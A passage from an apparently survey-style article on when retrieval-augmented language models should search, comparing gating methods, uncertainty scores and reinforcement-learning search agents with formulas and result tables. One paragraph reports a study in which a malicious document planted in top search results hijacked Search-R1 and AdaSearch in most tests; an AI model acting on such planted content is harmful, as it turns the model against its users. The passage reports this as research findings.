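The popularity gate does have the advantage of adding almost no computation. Producing the final answer accounted for more than 99% of the total. The gate that used the most computation, calling the model about 30 times per question, needed roughly a hundred times as much. The popularity gate also made 20% fewer searches than always retrieving, for about the same accuracy, which may be useful if searches are slow or expensive.

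These results don't contradict the gains on PopQA. Llama-3.1-8B is below the size at which Mallen and colleagues saw much benefit, and three of the six datasets consist of questions that combine several facts. The classifiers also had no separate threshold for each relation type. Popularity may still help decide when a large model should retrieve for simple questions, but on this evidence it does not work as a general-purpose rule for small models.

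Counts from a model's own training text might work better than page views. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted names in the 4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2, a family of open models. Their first check triggers retrieval when the names in a question occur fewer than 1,000 times on average. On 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 20.1% without retrieval, 23.7% when it always retrieved once, and 27.6% with this check, which triggered retrieval for 76% of questions.

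If nothing else differed between the last two systems, the whole 3.9-point gain came from the 24% of questions for which the check skipped retrieval and the model answered from memory. Accuracy on those questions would have to be about 16 points higher without a passage than with one. That effect is surprisingly large, and part of it may come from other differences, since the researchers ran the always-retrieve system with separately released code. Marina and colleagues found no gain from using name counts on the same dataset, but they used a different model and counted names in a text collection that was not its training data. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

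The count check also handles new subjects better than a page-view check does. A name that first appeared after training has a count near zero, so the check triggers retrieval even if many people are now reading about it. The check doesn't help when a familiar subject has changed, because the old mentions keep the count high.

When Ni and colleagues held other measures constant, accuracy was most closely related to how often the subject and the correct answer appear in the same Wikipedia article. A gate that looks only at the question can't use this count because it doesn't have an answer yet, but a system can check an answer the model has drafted. Min and colleagues' second check does this for each sentence the model writes. If the training text never mentions two linked names near each other, the system searches and has the model rewrite the sentence. Adding this check raised accuracy from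 27.6% to 32.7%, but it also raised searches per question from 0.76 to 2.61.

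## Retrieving when the model is uncertain

A retrieval gate has to predict whether a particular model can answer a particular question. A subject's page views are a limited guide because they are the same for every model and every fact about that subject. The best evidence may come from the model itself. If its output or internal activity differs measurably when it is guessing, a gate can use that difference without looking up the subject. Such a gate could handle questions with no clear subject and obscure facts about famous people.

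### Improbable words

A model assigns a probability to every token it generates, and a low probability on a name or a date may mean that it is guessing. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, which uses these probabilities to decide when to search during answers several sentences long. The model drafts its next sentence without retrieved text. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise, it searches using the draft as the query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its prompt. Raising θ makes the system search more often, from never at 0 to every sentence at 1.

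Using a draft sentence as the search query can retrieve the wrong pages if the draft contains an error. In the FLARE paper's example, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania instead of the University of Delaware, and a search for that sentence could return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore removes low-probability tokens from the query, or has a second model write a question that those tokens would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

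On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, davinci-003 scored 28.2% by exact match without retrieval, 39.4% with one search and 51.0% with FLARE. Most of the gain over one search probably came from better queries. With a search for every sentence, the score rose from 39.0% to 48.8% when the query was a draft of the next sentence rather than the previous sentence. Accuracy levelled off once the system searched for about 60% of sentences, so skipping the rest saved searches but didn't improve the answers.

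Timing mattered more on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. A single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. Accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than half of the sentences.

A low probability doesn't always point to a missing fact. If a sentence could be phrased in five ways, each wording may get a modest probability even when the model has the fact firmly stored. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to filter out such cases. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for the token at position *i* is

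*H*ᵢ = −Σ *p*ᵢ(*v*) ln *p*ᵢ(*v*),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. The gate then computes

score = *H*ᵢ · *a*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to this one, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much the later text draws on it. The last factor, *s*ᵢ, is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for everything else. A year with an entropy of 2 and an attention weight of 0.4 scores 0.8, while "the" always scores 0. If a score exceeds the threshold, the system searches for the earlier words that received the most attention at that point.

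With Llama-2-13B on 2WikiMultihopQA, DRAGIN scored 30.4%, compared with 24.5% for a single search and 22.4% for the researchers' own version of FLARE. To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers had several methods write queries the same way and tested them on IIRC, another set of complex questions. DRAGIN's timing scored 18.7%, compared with 17.1% for searching after every sentence and 12.8% for FLARE's timing. But a single search before the model began to answer scored 19.6% on IIRC, so well-timed searches did not always beat the simplest policy. DRAGIN also needs attention weights, which some commercial services don't supply.

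A simpler method averages entropy over the first few tokens of an answer. *L-RAG* (Voloshyn, 2026) tested this with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on 500 questions about documents that the model first saw only in summary. Mean entropy was 1.72 for correct answers and 2.20 for wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant, but the two useful thresholds, 0.5 and 1.0, are below both averages, so even a typical correct answer still led to a search. With the threshold at 1.0, the model skipped 26% of searches and was 76.0% accurate, compared with 77.8% when it always retrieved.

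### Disagreement among sampled answers

Phrasing matters less if a gate compares whole answers. The system asks the same question several times with random sampling switched on, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and applies the entropy formula to each group's share of the samples:

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ.

Suppose a model names a film's director ten times. If nine samples agree and one differs, then

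*H* = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If the answers split 4, 3 and 3 among three names, then

*H* = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09 nats.

A gate with a threshold of 0.7 would answer the first question from memory and retrieve text for the second. The score ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when they all differ. The grouping must be accurate, because a program that counts "Rodriguez" and "Robert Rodriguez" as different people can raise the score even when all ten answers name the same person.

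This method misses consistent errors. If the model names the same wrong director ten times, the entropy is 0, which is lower than for the 9-to-1 split, where the majority answer may well be right. Any threshold low enough to catch the error would make the system search for every question. Such errors are most likely when a model has a strong default guess, such as the few cities ChatGPT tends to name as birthplaces. They are also likely when a fact has changed since training, because the model may give the old answer every time.

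Comparing answers across languages or models can expose some of these errors. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compares methods including Rowen, which asks the question in both English and Chinese, or checks the model's answers against those of a second model. Rowen still misses errors that appear in both languages or both models.

### Disagreement inside the network

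Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SeaKR*, measured disagreement before it reaches the wording. Their system generates 20 continuations of the same prompt and records the model's hidden state at the end of each, which is a vector from a middle layer of the network. It then puts the dot products of every pair of vectors in a table, called a Gram matrix, and calculates the determinant. For two vectors of length 1 separated by an angle φ, the determinant is

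1 − cos² φ = sin² φ,

which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. With 20 vectors the principle is the same, and a higher score means more disagreement. The system searches if the score exceeds a threshold.

One test question asked whether Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer. The model drafted a wrong birth date for Jodorowsky, 7 July 1929. Its score was −4.4 (presumably a logarithm, since the determinant can't be negative), above the threshold of −6, so the system searched. It then tried each of the top three passages in the prompt and kept the one that lowered the score most, which gave the correct date, 17 February 1929. The search engine's top result was a passage about the funding of one of Jodorowsky's films.

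Choosing when to search contributed little to SeaKR's accuracy. When Llama-2-7B searched at every step instead of only when it was uncertain, exact match fell from 31.4% to 29.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 27.4% to 26.8% on HotpotQA and from 25.6% to 25.4% on Natural Questions. With 500 questions per dataset, those differences are 12, 3 and 1 questions. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, choosing among the retrieved passages mattered more than choosing when to search. SeaKR also needs access to the model's internals and, like methods that compare written answers, can miss errors the model makes consistently.

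### Gates that learn from examples

Developers can also train a gate on questions for which they know whether retrieval helped. *Adaptive-RAG* (2024) uses a small language model to read the question and choose between no search, one search and repeated searches. It labels training questions by running all three strategies and recording the one with the fewest searches that gives a correct answer. It adds further labels by assuming that questions from simple datasets need one search and those from multi-step datasets need several.

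The classifier's only input is the question, and the wording of a question is a better guide to how many steps are needed to answer it than to whether a model has stored the answer. For example, "Who was the director of Black?" looks as simple as the same question about *Titanic*. The labels also reflect what one model could answer, so a stronger model would need new labels.

*Self-RAG* (2023) trains the model to decide when to retrieve. Training adds special tokens to the model's vocabulary, including one that marks whether to retrieve, with the values "yes", "no" and "continue". Other tokens rate whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports what the model has written. The model makes these decisions as part of ordinary text generation, but only developers who can retrain the model can use this method.

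Decisions learned this way may not carry over to other kinds of question. According to Yao and colleagues, Self-RAG's training data came from GPT-4 and started from questions in Natural Questions. In their tests, Self-RAG scored 32.3% on that dataset, ahead of SeaKR's 25.6%. On 2WikiMultihopQA it scored 4.6%, while a Llama-2 model of the same size scored 14.6% without retrieval. Strict marking probably exaggerates the failure, because by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, Self-RAG scored 19.6% and Llama-2 scored 22.3%.

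Self-RAG's evaluation also used a rare-entity subset of PopQA, with 1,399 questions about subjects that get fewer than 100 page views a month. Later papers often report results on this subset as if it were the full PopQA. The subset is a good test of how well a system uses retrieved text about obscure subjects, but a poor test of how well it decides when to search, because searching is nearly always the right choice for these questions.

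*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) mostly removes the choice of whether to retrieve. It trained models to generate a special token that queries a database of facts whenever they are about to state one. During training, 10% of lookups returned a failure signal, so the models learned to fall back on memory when the database has no entry. Other developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to search.

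### Thirty-five methods compared

Most of these papers used different models, prompts or datasets, so their scores are hard to compare. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 35 methods under the same conditions, using the same model, retriever and six question sets as Marina and colleagues. Eight were recent systems such as FLARE and SeaKR, and 27 were general-purpose uncertainty estimates, such as the highest token entropy in an answer. Of the study's ten metrics, three measured answer quality, two measured efficiency, and five measured how well a method detected which questions the model could answer from memory.

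The table gives averages over the six datasets. The last row, from Marina and colleagues, shows a gate that searches exactly when the model's closed-book answer is wrong.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Model calls per question | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 32.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always retrieve once | 38.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Search at every reasoning step (IRCoT) | 39.7 | 3.4 | 3.34 |
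| FLARE | 37.0 | 3.6 | 2.59 |
| DRAGIN | 41.1 | 5.0 | 2.51 |
| SeaKR | 37.8 | 13.1 | 1.60 |
| Rowen, with a second model | 37.5 | 32.4 | 7.78 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 40.3 | 3.2 | 1.85 |
| Highest token entropy | 39.3 | 1.8 | 0.82 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 39.4 | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| Perfect gate | 47.1 | 1.7 | 0.67 |

DRAGIN has the best average of the real methods because it searches repeatedly, which helps with questions that combine several facts. On the three multi-step datasets, it averaged 34.0%, compared with 29.5% for the method based on the similarity of sampled answers. On the three simpler datasets, which are closer to PopQA, the similarity method was slightly ahead (49.2% to 48.1%) and made about a quarter as many searches.

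The similarity method uses more computation than its average of 1.8 model calls suggests. That figure counts one call for the first answer and another whenever the method searches, so it evidently leaves out the extra samples needed to measure agreement. Token entropy needs no extra samples, so its figure doesn't have this problem. The simple methods still ran faster, since all 27 uncertainty estimates together took less than an hour, compared with about 6 hours for SeaKR and 18 each for DRAGIN and FLARE.

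The researchers used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well each method detected which questions the model could answer. AUC is the chance that a question the model gets wrong receives a higher uncertainty score than one it gets right, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DRAGIN averaged 0.52 and mean token entropy 0.68. SeaKR did well on simple questions, with 0.78 on TriviaQA, but fell to 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Across methods, AUC had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the final answers.

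DRAGIN and SeaKR are designed to search only when the model is uncertain, but the published error rates imply that they treated every question as needing a search, including the 64% of TriviaQA questions that the model could answer alone. Their accuracy must therefore have come from how they searched and used the results, rather than from choosing when to search.

All the real methods fall well short of the perfect gate. The similarity method closes only half a point of the 8.2-point gap between the better fixed policy for each dataset and the perfect gate. Even that may overstate its performance, because the researchers trained several classifiers on each uncertainty score and reported the best one. When they trained a gate on one dataset and tested it on another, accuracy usually fell by less than a relative 4%, though the gates tended to search more often.

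### Asking commercial models how sure they are

Gates based on entropy or hidden states are often impossible with commercial models, whose providers may not reveal token probabilities. A developer can still ask the model to state its confidence. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, using 500 questions from each of the same six datasets.

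Each model first gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system fetched up to five passages and the model answered again. The researchers used separate questions to choose the thresholds, which were 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and 0.9 for Claude. GPT-5.5 and Gemini therefore skipped the search only when they reported complete certainty. The search covered collections of 6,000 to 18,000 documents built from the datasets, which are probably easier to search than all of Wikipedia.

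| Policy | Mean F1 | Passages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 |
| Random gate with the same number of searches | 0.459 | 3.93 |
| Confidence gate | 0.483 | 3.95 |
| Better of never and always for each question | 0.523 | 3.97 |

The confidence gate retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving, but it used 28.2% more tokens because every question needed an initial model call to get the confidence. It would save money only if searches were expensive relative to model calls.

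The gate scored higher than always retrieving in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. After correction for the number of comparisons, only three differences were statistically significant, two in the gate's favour and one against it. Gemini shows both outcomes. On TriviaQA, it searched for only 19% of questions with the gate and scored 0.765, compared with 0.742 when it always retrieved and 0.756 when it never did. On Natural Questions, it searched for 45% and scored 0.368, compared with 0.415 when it always retrieved.

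The average gain of 0.016 over always retrieving is weak evidence that the gate chose well. GPT-5.5 had the same average gain even though it searched for 98.5% of questions. Its gate skipped almost nothing, so the different prompts or chance variation between runs must account for most of its gain. The 0.024 lead over the random gate is weak evidence too, because the researchers built the random gate's results from the answers in the "never" and "always" runs.

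Low confidence predicted which questions would benefit from retrieval modestly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.628. The stated confidence was also far too high. Gemini's averaged 0.875, but only 37.5% of its answers were exact matches, although strict marking accounts for some of that gap. Confidence scores are therefore more useful for ranking questions than as probabilities, and a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

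### What perfect self-knowledge leaves out

Even a gate that could always tell whether the model's own answer was right would waste most of its searches. The perfect gate in the 2025 comparison searches on 67 of every 100 questions and raises accuracy from 32.8% to 47.1%, so only about 14 of those 67 searches correct an answer. In the rest, the answer stays wrong, either because the search failed or because the model could not use what it found. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the six datasets, the gate searches on 89 of every 100 questions and corrects about 6 answers. A gate that could also predict which searches would not help would be just as accurate with about a fifth as many searches.

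Real gates have only a probability that the model will answer correctly, and in that case ignoring search quality can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and the gate has this figure. Suppose also that the search has a 60% chance of finding a passage with the answer to the first question, but only a 20% chance for the second. Under the break-even rule with davinci-003's rates, retrieval would raise expected accuracy to 53% on the first question and lower it to 26% on the second. A gate based on uncertainty alone would have to retrieve for both questions or for neither.

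Ambiguous questions can also make such a gate trigger an unnecessary search. When asked who wrote *Rage*, a model may give several names even if it has correctly stored the author of every book with that title. The high entropy triggers a search, which may return a page about only one of the books. Asking the user which book they mean would be more useful.

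## Models trained to decide when to search

Most of the gates described so far are outside the model, but since early 2025 researchers have trained models to issue search calls themselves while they reason. Such a model can look up one part of a question, recall another part, and search again if the first results don't help. Nobody has to choose a threshold, but the training must teach the model when a search is worth making.

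### Search calls during reasoning

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search in this way. The prompt tells the model to reason first and, if it lacks some knowledge, to write a query between two special markers. When the closing marker appears, a program pauses the model, runs the query on a copy of Wikipedia and pastes the top three passages into the text. The model then continues reasoning and can search again or answer, within a fixed number of steps.

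These models are trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In Search-R1, the score is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to write examples of good searches. *ReSearch* (2025), another early system, also trains models to search without worked examples of reasoning.

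The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model scored 45.7% on PopQA. An untrained model of the same size scored 39.2% with one round of retrieval, and a model that had the same kind of training but no search scored 20.2%. Strict marking probably favors the trained models slightly, because training also teaches them the expected answer format. Search-R1 searched more often as training went on.

### The reward for searching

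A simple formula shows why. Suppose each attempt earns

*R* = *C* − *λn*,

where *C* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of searches, and *λ* is the charge for each search. Search-R1 corresponds to *λ* = 0. The table applies the formula to three invented questions and gives the average reward for each choice.

| | Well-known fact | Obscure fact | Hard question with several steps |
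|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer from memory | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| Chance of a correct answer with search | 92% | 70% | 12% |
| Searches needed | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reward at *λ* = 0, memory / search | 0.90 / **0.92** | 0.05 / **0.70** | 0.02 / **0.12** |
| Reward at *λ* = 0.05, memory / search | **0.90** / 0.87 | 0.05 / **0.65** | **0.02** / −0.03 |

Without a penalty for searching, the model earns a higher expected reward by searching whenever it improves accuracy, even by only two percentage points. If memory and search were equally accurate, the model would still have no reason to skip the search. A penalty of 0.05 stops the model from searching for the well-known fact, but it also stops it from searching on the hard question, where search makes a correct answer six times as likely.

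If the penalty *λ* matched the resources a search really uses, skipping the search would be right under the break-even rule. But researchers usually choose *λ* to make training work, not to match those resources. The 12% may also reflect a model that hasn't yet learned to search well. If the penalty stops it from searching, it won't get the practice it needs to improve.

In trial runs reported in *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), when only correct answers were rewarded, attempts without a search had almost disappeared by step 50 of training. The share of searches made after the model already had enough evidence rose to about half. A fixed penalty for searching reduced the number of searches, but accuracy was lower and training collapsed at around step 250.

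The choice of training questions may add to the habit. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a survey of systems that carry out long investigations on the web, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend training on questions that a model can't answer from memory alone. That makes sense for teaching a model to search, but it leaves few examples where the model should answer directly.

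### Separating the decision from the answer

*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the decision to search separately instead of penalizing searches. One model is trained on three prompts. Under the memory prompt, it answers from its own knowledge. Under the search prompt, it can make up to three searches. Under the decision prompt, it only judges whether its own knowledge is sufficient for the question.

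Training has two stages. In the first, the model attempts each question ten times with the memory prompt and five times with the search prompt, and gets a reward of 1 for each exact match. In the second, more answers are first sampled from memory. If at least half of them are correct, the right decision for that question is "yes", meaning that the model can answer from memory, and otherwise it is "no". The model is then trained on the decision prompt, where it writes out its reasoning before deciding and gets a reward of 1 if the decision is right.

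In use, the model gets the decision prompt first, and its decision determines which of the other two prompts it gets next. The training labels depend on the answer key, so a question that the model always gets wrong with the same answer is labeled as needing a search. A threshold on disagreement among sampled answers would miss that question because the sampled answers agree. Whether this labeling helps with new questions depends on how well the model generalizes from its training examples.

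Lin and colleagues also proposed a score for the decision itself, the search-decision F1. Precision is the share of questions answered without a search that the model gets right. Recall is the share of questions it could answer from memory for which it doesn't search. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a model can answer 30 of 100 questions from memory. It skips the search on 40 questions, including 24 of those 30. Its precision is 24/40 = 60%, its recall is 24/30 = 80%, and its F1 is 69%.

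The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over PopQA and six other datasets. All figures except those in the last column are percentages. In the penalized version, the reward for a correct answer falls by 0.05 for each search, and the reward for a wrong answer is zero. IKEA is another method, described below.

| Training | Accuracy | Decision F1 | Precision | Recall | Searches per question |
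|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (Search-R1) | 38.1 | 0.1 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 1.64 |
| Penalty for each search | 33.2 | 47.3 | 36.1 | 76.8 | 0.77 |
| IKEA | 35.3 | 47.7 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 0.88 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 54.0 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 1.08 |

AdaSearch made 34% fewer searches than Search-R1 and was about 2 points less accurate. It was 2.8 points more accurate than the penalized model. Its large lead over Search-R1 in F1 means little, because any model that always searches gets an F1 of zero.

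A model that never searches is a more useful baseline. Lin and colleagues report its F1 as 23.1%, the same as its accuracy, but their formula gives an average of about 36% over the seven datasets because the model's recall is 100%. AdaSearch is still clearly better, though by less than in the published figures.

At 45.1% precision, AdaSearch got more than half of the answers wrong when it skipped the search. A search would not have corrected all of them. Raising the threshold for a "yes" from half of the sampled answers to 90% increased precision to 55.9% and accuracy to 36.8%, with 1.21 searches per question.

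On PopQA, AdaSearch scored 42.8% and Search-R1 43.9%. The gap was wider with Llama-3.2-3B, where AdaSearch scored 40.4% and Search-R1 44.8%. Always searching was therefore the most accurate policy for these small models, as Mallen and colleagues found for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Here, the main benefit of better decisions about when to search was fewer searches.

Searching less can also reduce exposure to harmful text. When the researchers planted a malicious document at the top of the first search results, the attack succeeded against Search-R1 in 91.7% of tests and against AdaSearch in 76.7%. AdaSearch searched in only 80% of these tests, so it never retrieved the document in the rest.

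### Knowing when to stop

AdaSearch decides only once whether to search, before it starts on the question. A model can also waste searches later, so Tang and colleagues distinguish unnecessary searches, on questions the model could answer from memory, from redundant ones, made after it has enough evidence. During training, their system attempts each question several times with search off and several times with it on. The results determine the penalty, scaled by *α*, for a correct answer that used *N* searches.

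| Result of the attempts | Penalty |
|---|---|
| At least two correct without search | *αN* |
| None correct without search, at least one correct with it | *α* · max(0, *N* − *N*ₘᵢₙ) |
| Anything else | None |

Here *N*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt. If one attempt succeeds with two searches, another that succeeds with five is penalized for the three extra searches. The penalty applies only to correct answers, and only after accuracy on a separate set of questions stops improving.

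The system keeps repeating these attempts because the model's abilities change during training. In one trial run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When the researchers instead judged every question once, using the untrained model, the accuracy of their 3-billion-parameter model fell from 45.8% to 42.8%. Applying penalties from the start lowered it to 40.9%. These results support the idea that a model needs to learn to search before it learns to limit its searches.

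The 7-billion-parameter model searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1. Redundant searches fell from 18.9% of all searches to 6.3%. Its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, was 48.7% with an average of 0.97 searches per question, compared with 42.9% and 1.25 for Search-R1. Part of the accuracy gain may come from other differences in training, such as partial credit for nearly correct answers. A rival method, HiPRAG, was slightly more accurate at 49.8% but made 2.19 searches per question.

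IKEA, a 2025 method by Ziyang Huang and colleagues, uses the same reward for all questions but adds a small bonus for trying a search. In the version that Lin and colleagues tested, a correct answer after *n* searches earns 1 + 0.2(1 − *n*/3), where 3 is the maximum number of searches. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if the model searched and 0 if it didn't. Among the three invented questions above, memory earns more on the well-known fact (1.08 against 1.05) and search earns more on the hard question (0.16 against 0.02). However, the method is sensitive to other training settings, and its decision F1 was only 12.4% with the original ones.

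*R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares several attempts at the same question and gives a bonus to the correct ones with the fewest searches. The bonus grows with the variation in the number of searches and disappears if every attempt uses the same number. In one example, the model must work out who was president of the United States when Citibank was founded. It searches for the founding date, 1812, and then recalls James Madison from memory.

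Their system also trains the model to remember what it finds. A second model rewrites successful attempts as reasoning that needs no search, and the main model trains on the rewritten text. On four sets of multi-step questions, the system averaged 1.61 searches and answered 55.2% correctly, while Search-R1 averaged 3.42 searches and answered 48.6% correctly. Memorization contributed little to the reduction in searches. Without it, the model made 1.84 searches instead of 1.74 on one dataset and 2.09 instead of 2.06 on another.

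*SOAR* (October 2026) has the model label information as internal or external and state which kind its answer relies on. These labels could make the model's decisions easier to inspect, but the model generates them like any other text, so they don't prove where an answer came from.

### Over-searching and abstention

A model may also search when it should say that the question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some contain a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Each has an answerable counterpart of similar length and subject.

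The researchers ran nine models with and without a search tool. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Correct abstention, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declined to give a definite answer, fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's headline figures, a 24.0% gain in accuracy and a 12.8% drop in correct abstention, are relative changes, equivalent to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

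The average loss overstates the effect on most of the models. The nine published scores without search average 53.6%, not 54.7%. Almost two thirds of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, though Kimi-K2 improved slightly.

Retrieved text may discourage abstention because few documents say that something is unknown. On unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents suggested that there was no answer. Models correctly abstained at least 89% of the time when all the documents suggested this, but less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. The questions also differed between these two cases, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

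Xie and colleagues measure the cost of searching in tokens per correctness:

TPC = Σ(*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) / Σ*correct*.

For each question, *g* is the number of tokens the model generates, *x* the number it reads and *s* the number of searches it makes. *Correct* is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise. A model that reads 200 tokens and generates 100 has a cost of 150. If it makes one search and reads 1,200 more tokens, the cost rises to 950.

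With search, average TPC doubled from 382 to 765. The real increase in cost is probably larger, because at the paper's prices of $5 per thousand searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens, one search costs as much as about 8,300 generated tokens, not 500. But a higher TPC doesn't by itself show waste, since TPC can rise even when every search improves an answer.

A second test gives more direct evidence. For questions that six of the models answered correctly, the researchers removed searches from the end of each attempt and made the model answer again. The models had averaged 0.620 searches per question, but 0.364 would have been enough for a correct answer. Even a very good decision rule might not reach 0.364, because the researchers found the minimum by checking the answers afterwards, and some correct answers with fewer searches may have been lucky. The test also leaves out searches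 from attempts that ended in a wrong answer.

Extra searches soon stopped improving the overall accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, which rose from 57.4% without search to 60.9% with a limit of three searches, then slipped to 60.1% with a limit of 19. Over the same range, TPC, a measure of the resources used per correct response, rose from 722 to 9,120. Poor search results also led to more searching. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a noisier collection of web pages, average TPC was 3.6 times as high.

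Telling models that they can decline unanswerable questions recovers some of the lost abstention. Across six models with search, this instruction raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%, and the cost per correct response fell by about a quarter.

Researchers do not agree on which searches are needless. In a separate test on questions that nobody can answer, Lin and colleagues counted searching as correct because the model could not answer from memory. AdaSearch searched every time and scored 100%, but all of those searches were needless by Xie and colleagues' standard.

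The Apple and Duke study tests commercial models with the researchers' own prompts and search tool, so its results may not carry over to assistants such as ChatGPT, which have their own instructions and search systems. GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Answering from memory instead of reading

Models can make the opposite mistake and rely on memory when they need to read. The penalized model in the AdaSearch tests often did this, and it answered only 36% of the questions correctly where it skipped the search. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) found a similar problem in a model without that penalty.

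Mainen gave GPT-4o-mini a collection of entries, ten to a page, and asked it to find one and submit its exact content. The model had to use tools to consult an index and open the right page. The entries were random codes, integers, or one-sentence encyclopedia facts about words such as "abattoir" and "acetylene". In most of the tests below, the index had two levels, with a list of sections leading to a list of pages. The figures are the percentage of trials in which the model submitted the right content.

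| Number of entries | Random codes | Integers | Encyclopedia facts | Encyclopedia facts, one-level index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 200 | 95 | 100 | 27 | 100 |
| 500 | 90 | 100 | 43 | 90 |

With 200 encyclopedia entries and a two-level index, the model used up its limit of 100,000 tokens in 22 of 30 trials. In at least half of the trials, it never opened a page. Mainen attributes this to the model recognizing the subject and generating an answer from memory instead of following the index. Knowing about a subject such as acetylene doesn't help, because the task is to report the contents of a particular page.

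Familiar content can't be the only cause, since the model did well on the same encyclopedia entries with a one-level index. The failure seems to happen only when the content is familiar and the lookup is longer. It may also be specific to an older model. GPT-5.4 made no errors with random codes, but Mainen did not test it on encyclopedia entries.

Mainen recommends using language models to build an index and an ordinary program to follow it. Developers could apply the same idea to questions whose answers must come from a particular document, such as a company's current price list. The system would fetch the document every time, even if the model seemed to know the answer.

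## When passage and memory disagree

A company's current price list should override anything a model has memorized about the company's prices. The choice is less obvious for most questions about the world, because a passage that contradicts the model's memory may correct an error or introduce one. Experiments on these knowledge conflicts can measure how often models follow the passage, but deciding how often they should requires assumptions about the source, the fact and the model.

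### Susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how easily a short piece of context changes a model's answers about a subject. For a question *q* about that subject, the persuasion score of a context *c* is

ψ(*c*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) ln [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)],

where the sum runs over possible answers *a*, and *p*(*a* | *q*) is the model's probability for an answer averaged over all contexts. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score:

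χ = Σ *p*(*c*) ψ(*c*) = *H*(*A* | *q*) − *H*(*A* | *C*, *q*).

This is the mutual information between the context and the answer. It measures, in nats, how much knowing which context was in the prompt reduces our uncertainty about the model's answer. A score of 0 means that the context does not affect the answer.

Suppose there are only two contexts, equally likely, one naming director A and the other director B. For an invented film, the model gives the name in the context 90% of the time. Averaged over both contexts, its answers split evenly between A and B, with an entropy of 0.693. Once we know the context, the entropy is 0.325, so the susceptibility is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Now take a famous film that A directed. The model always answers A when the context names A, and still answers A 80% of the time when the context names B. The average split is 90 to 10, with an entropy of 0.325.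 Knowing the context reduces this to 0.250, so the susceptibility is 0.325 − 0.250 = 0.075.

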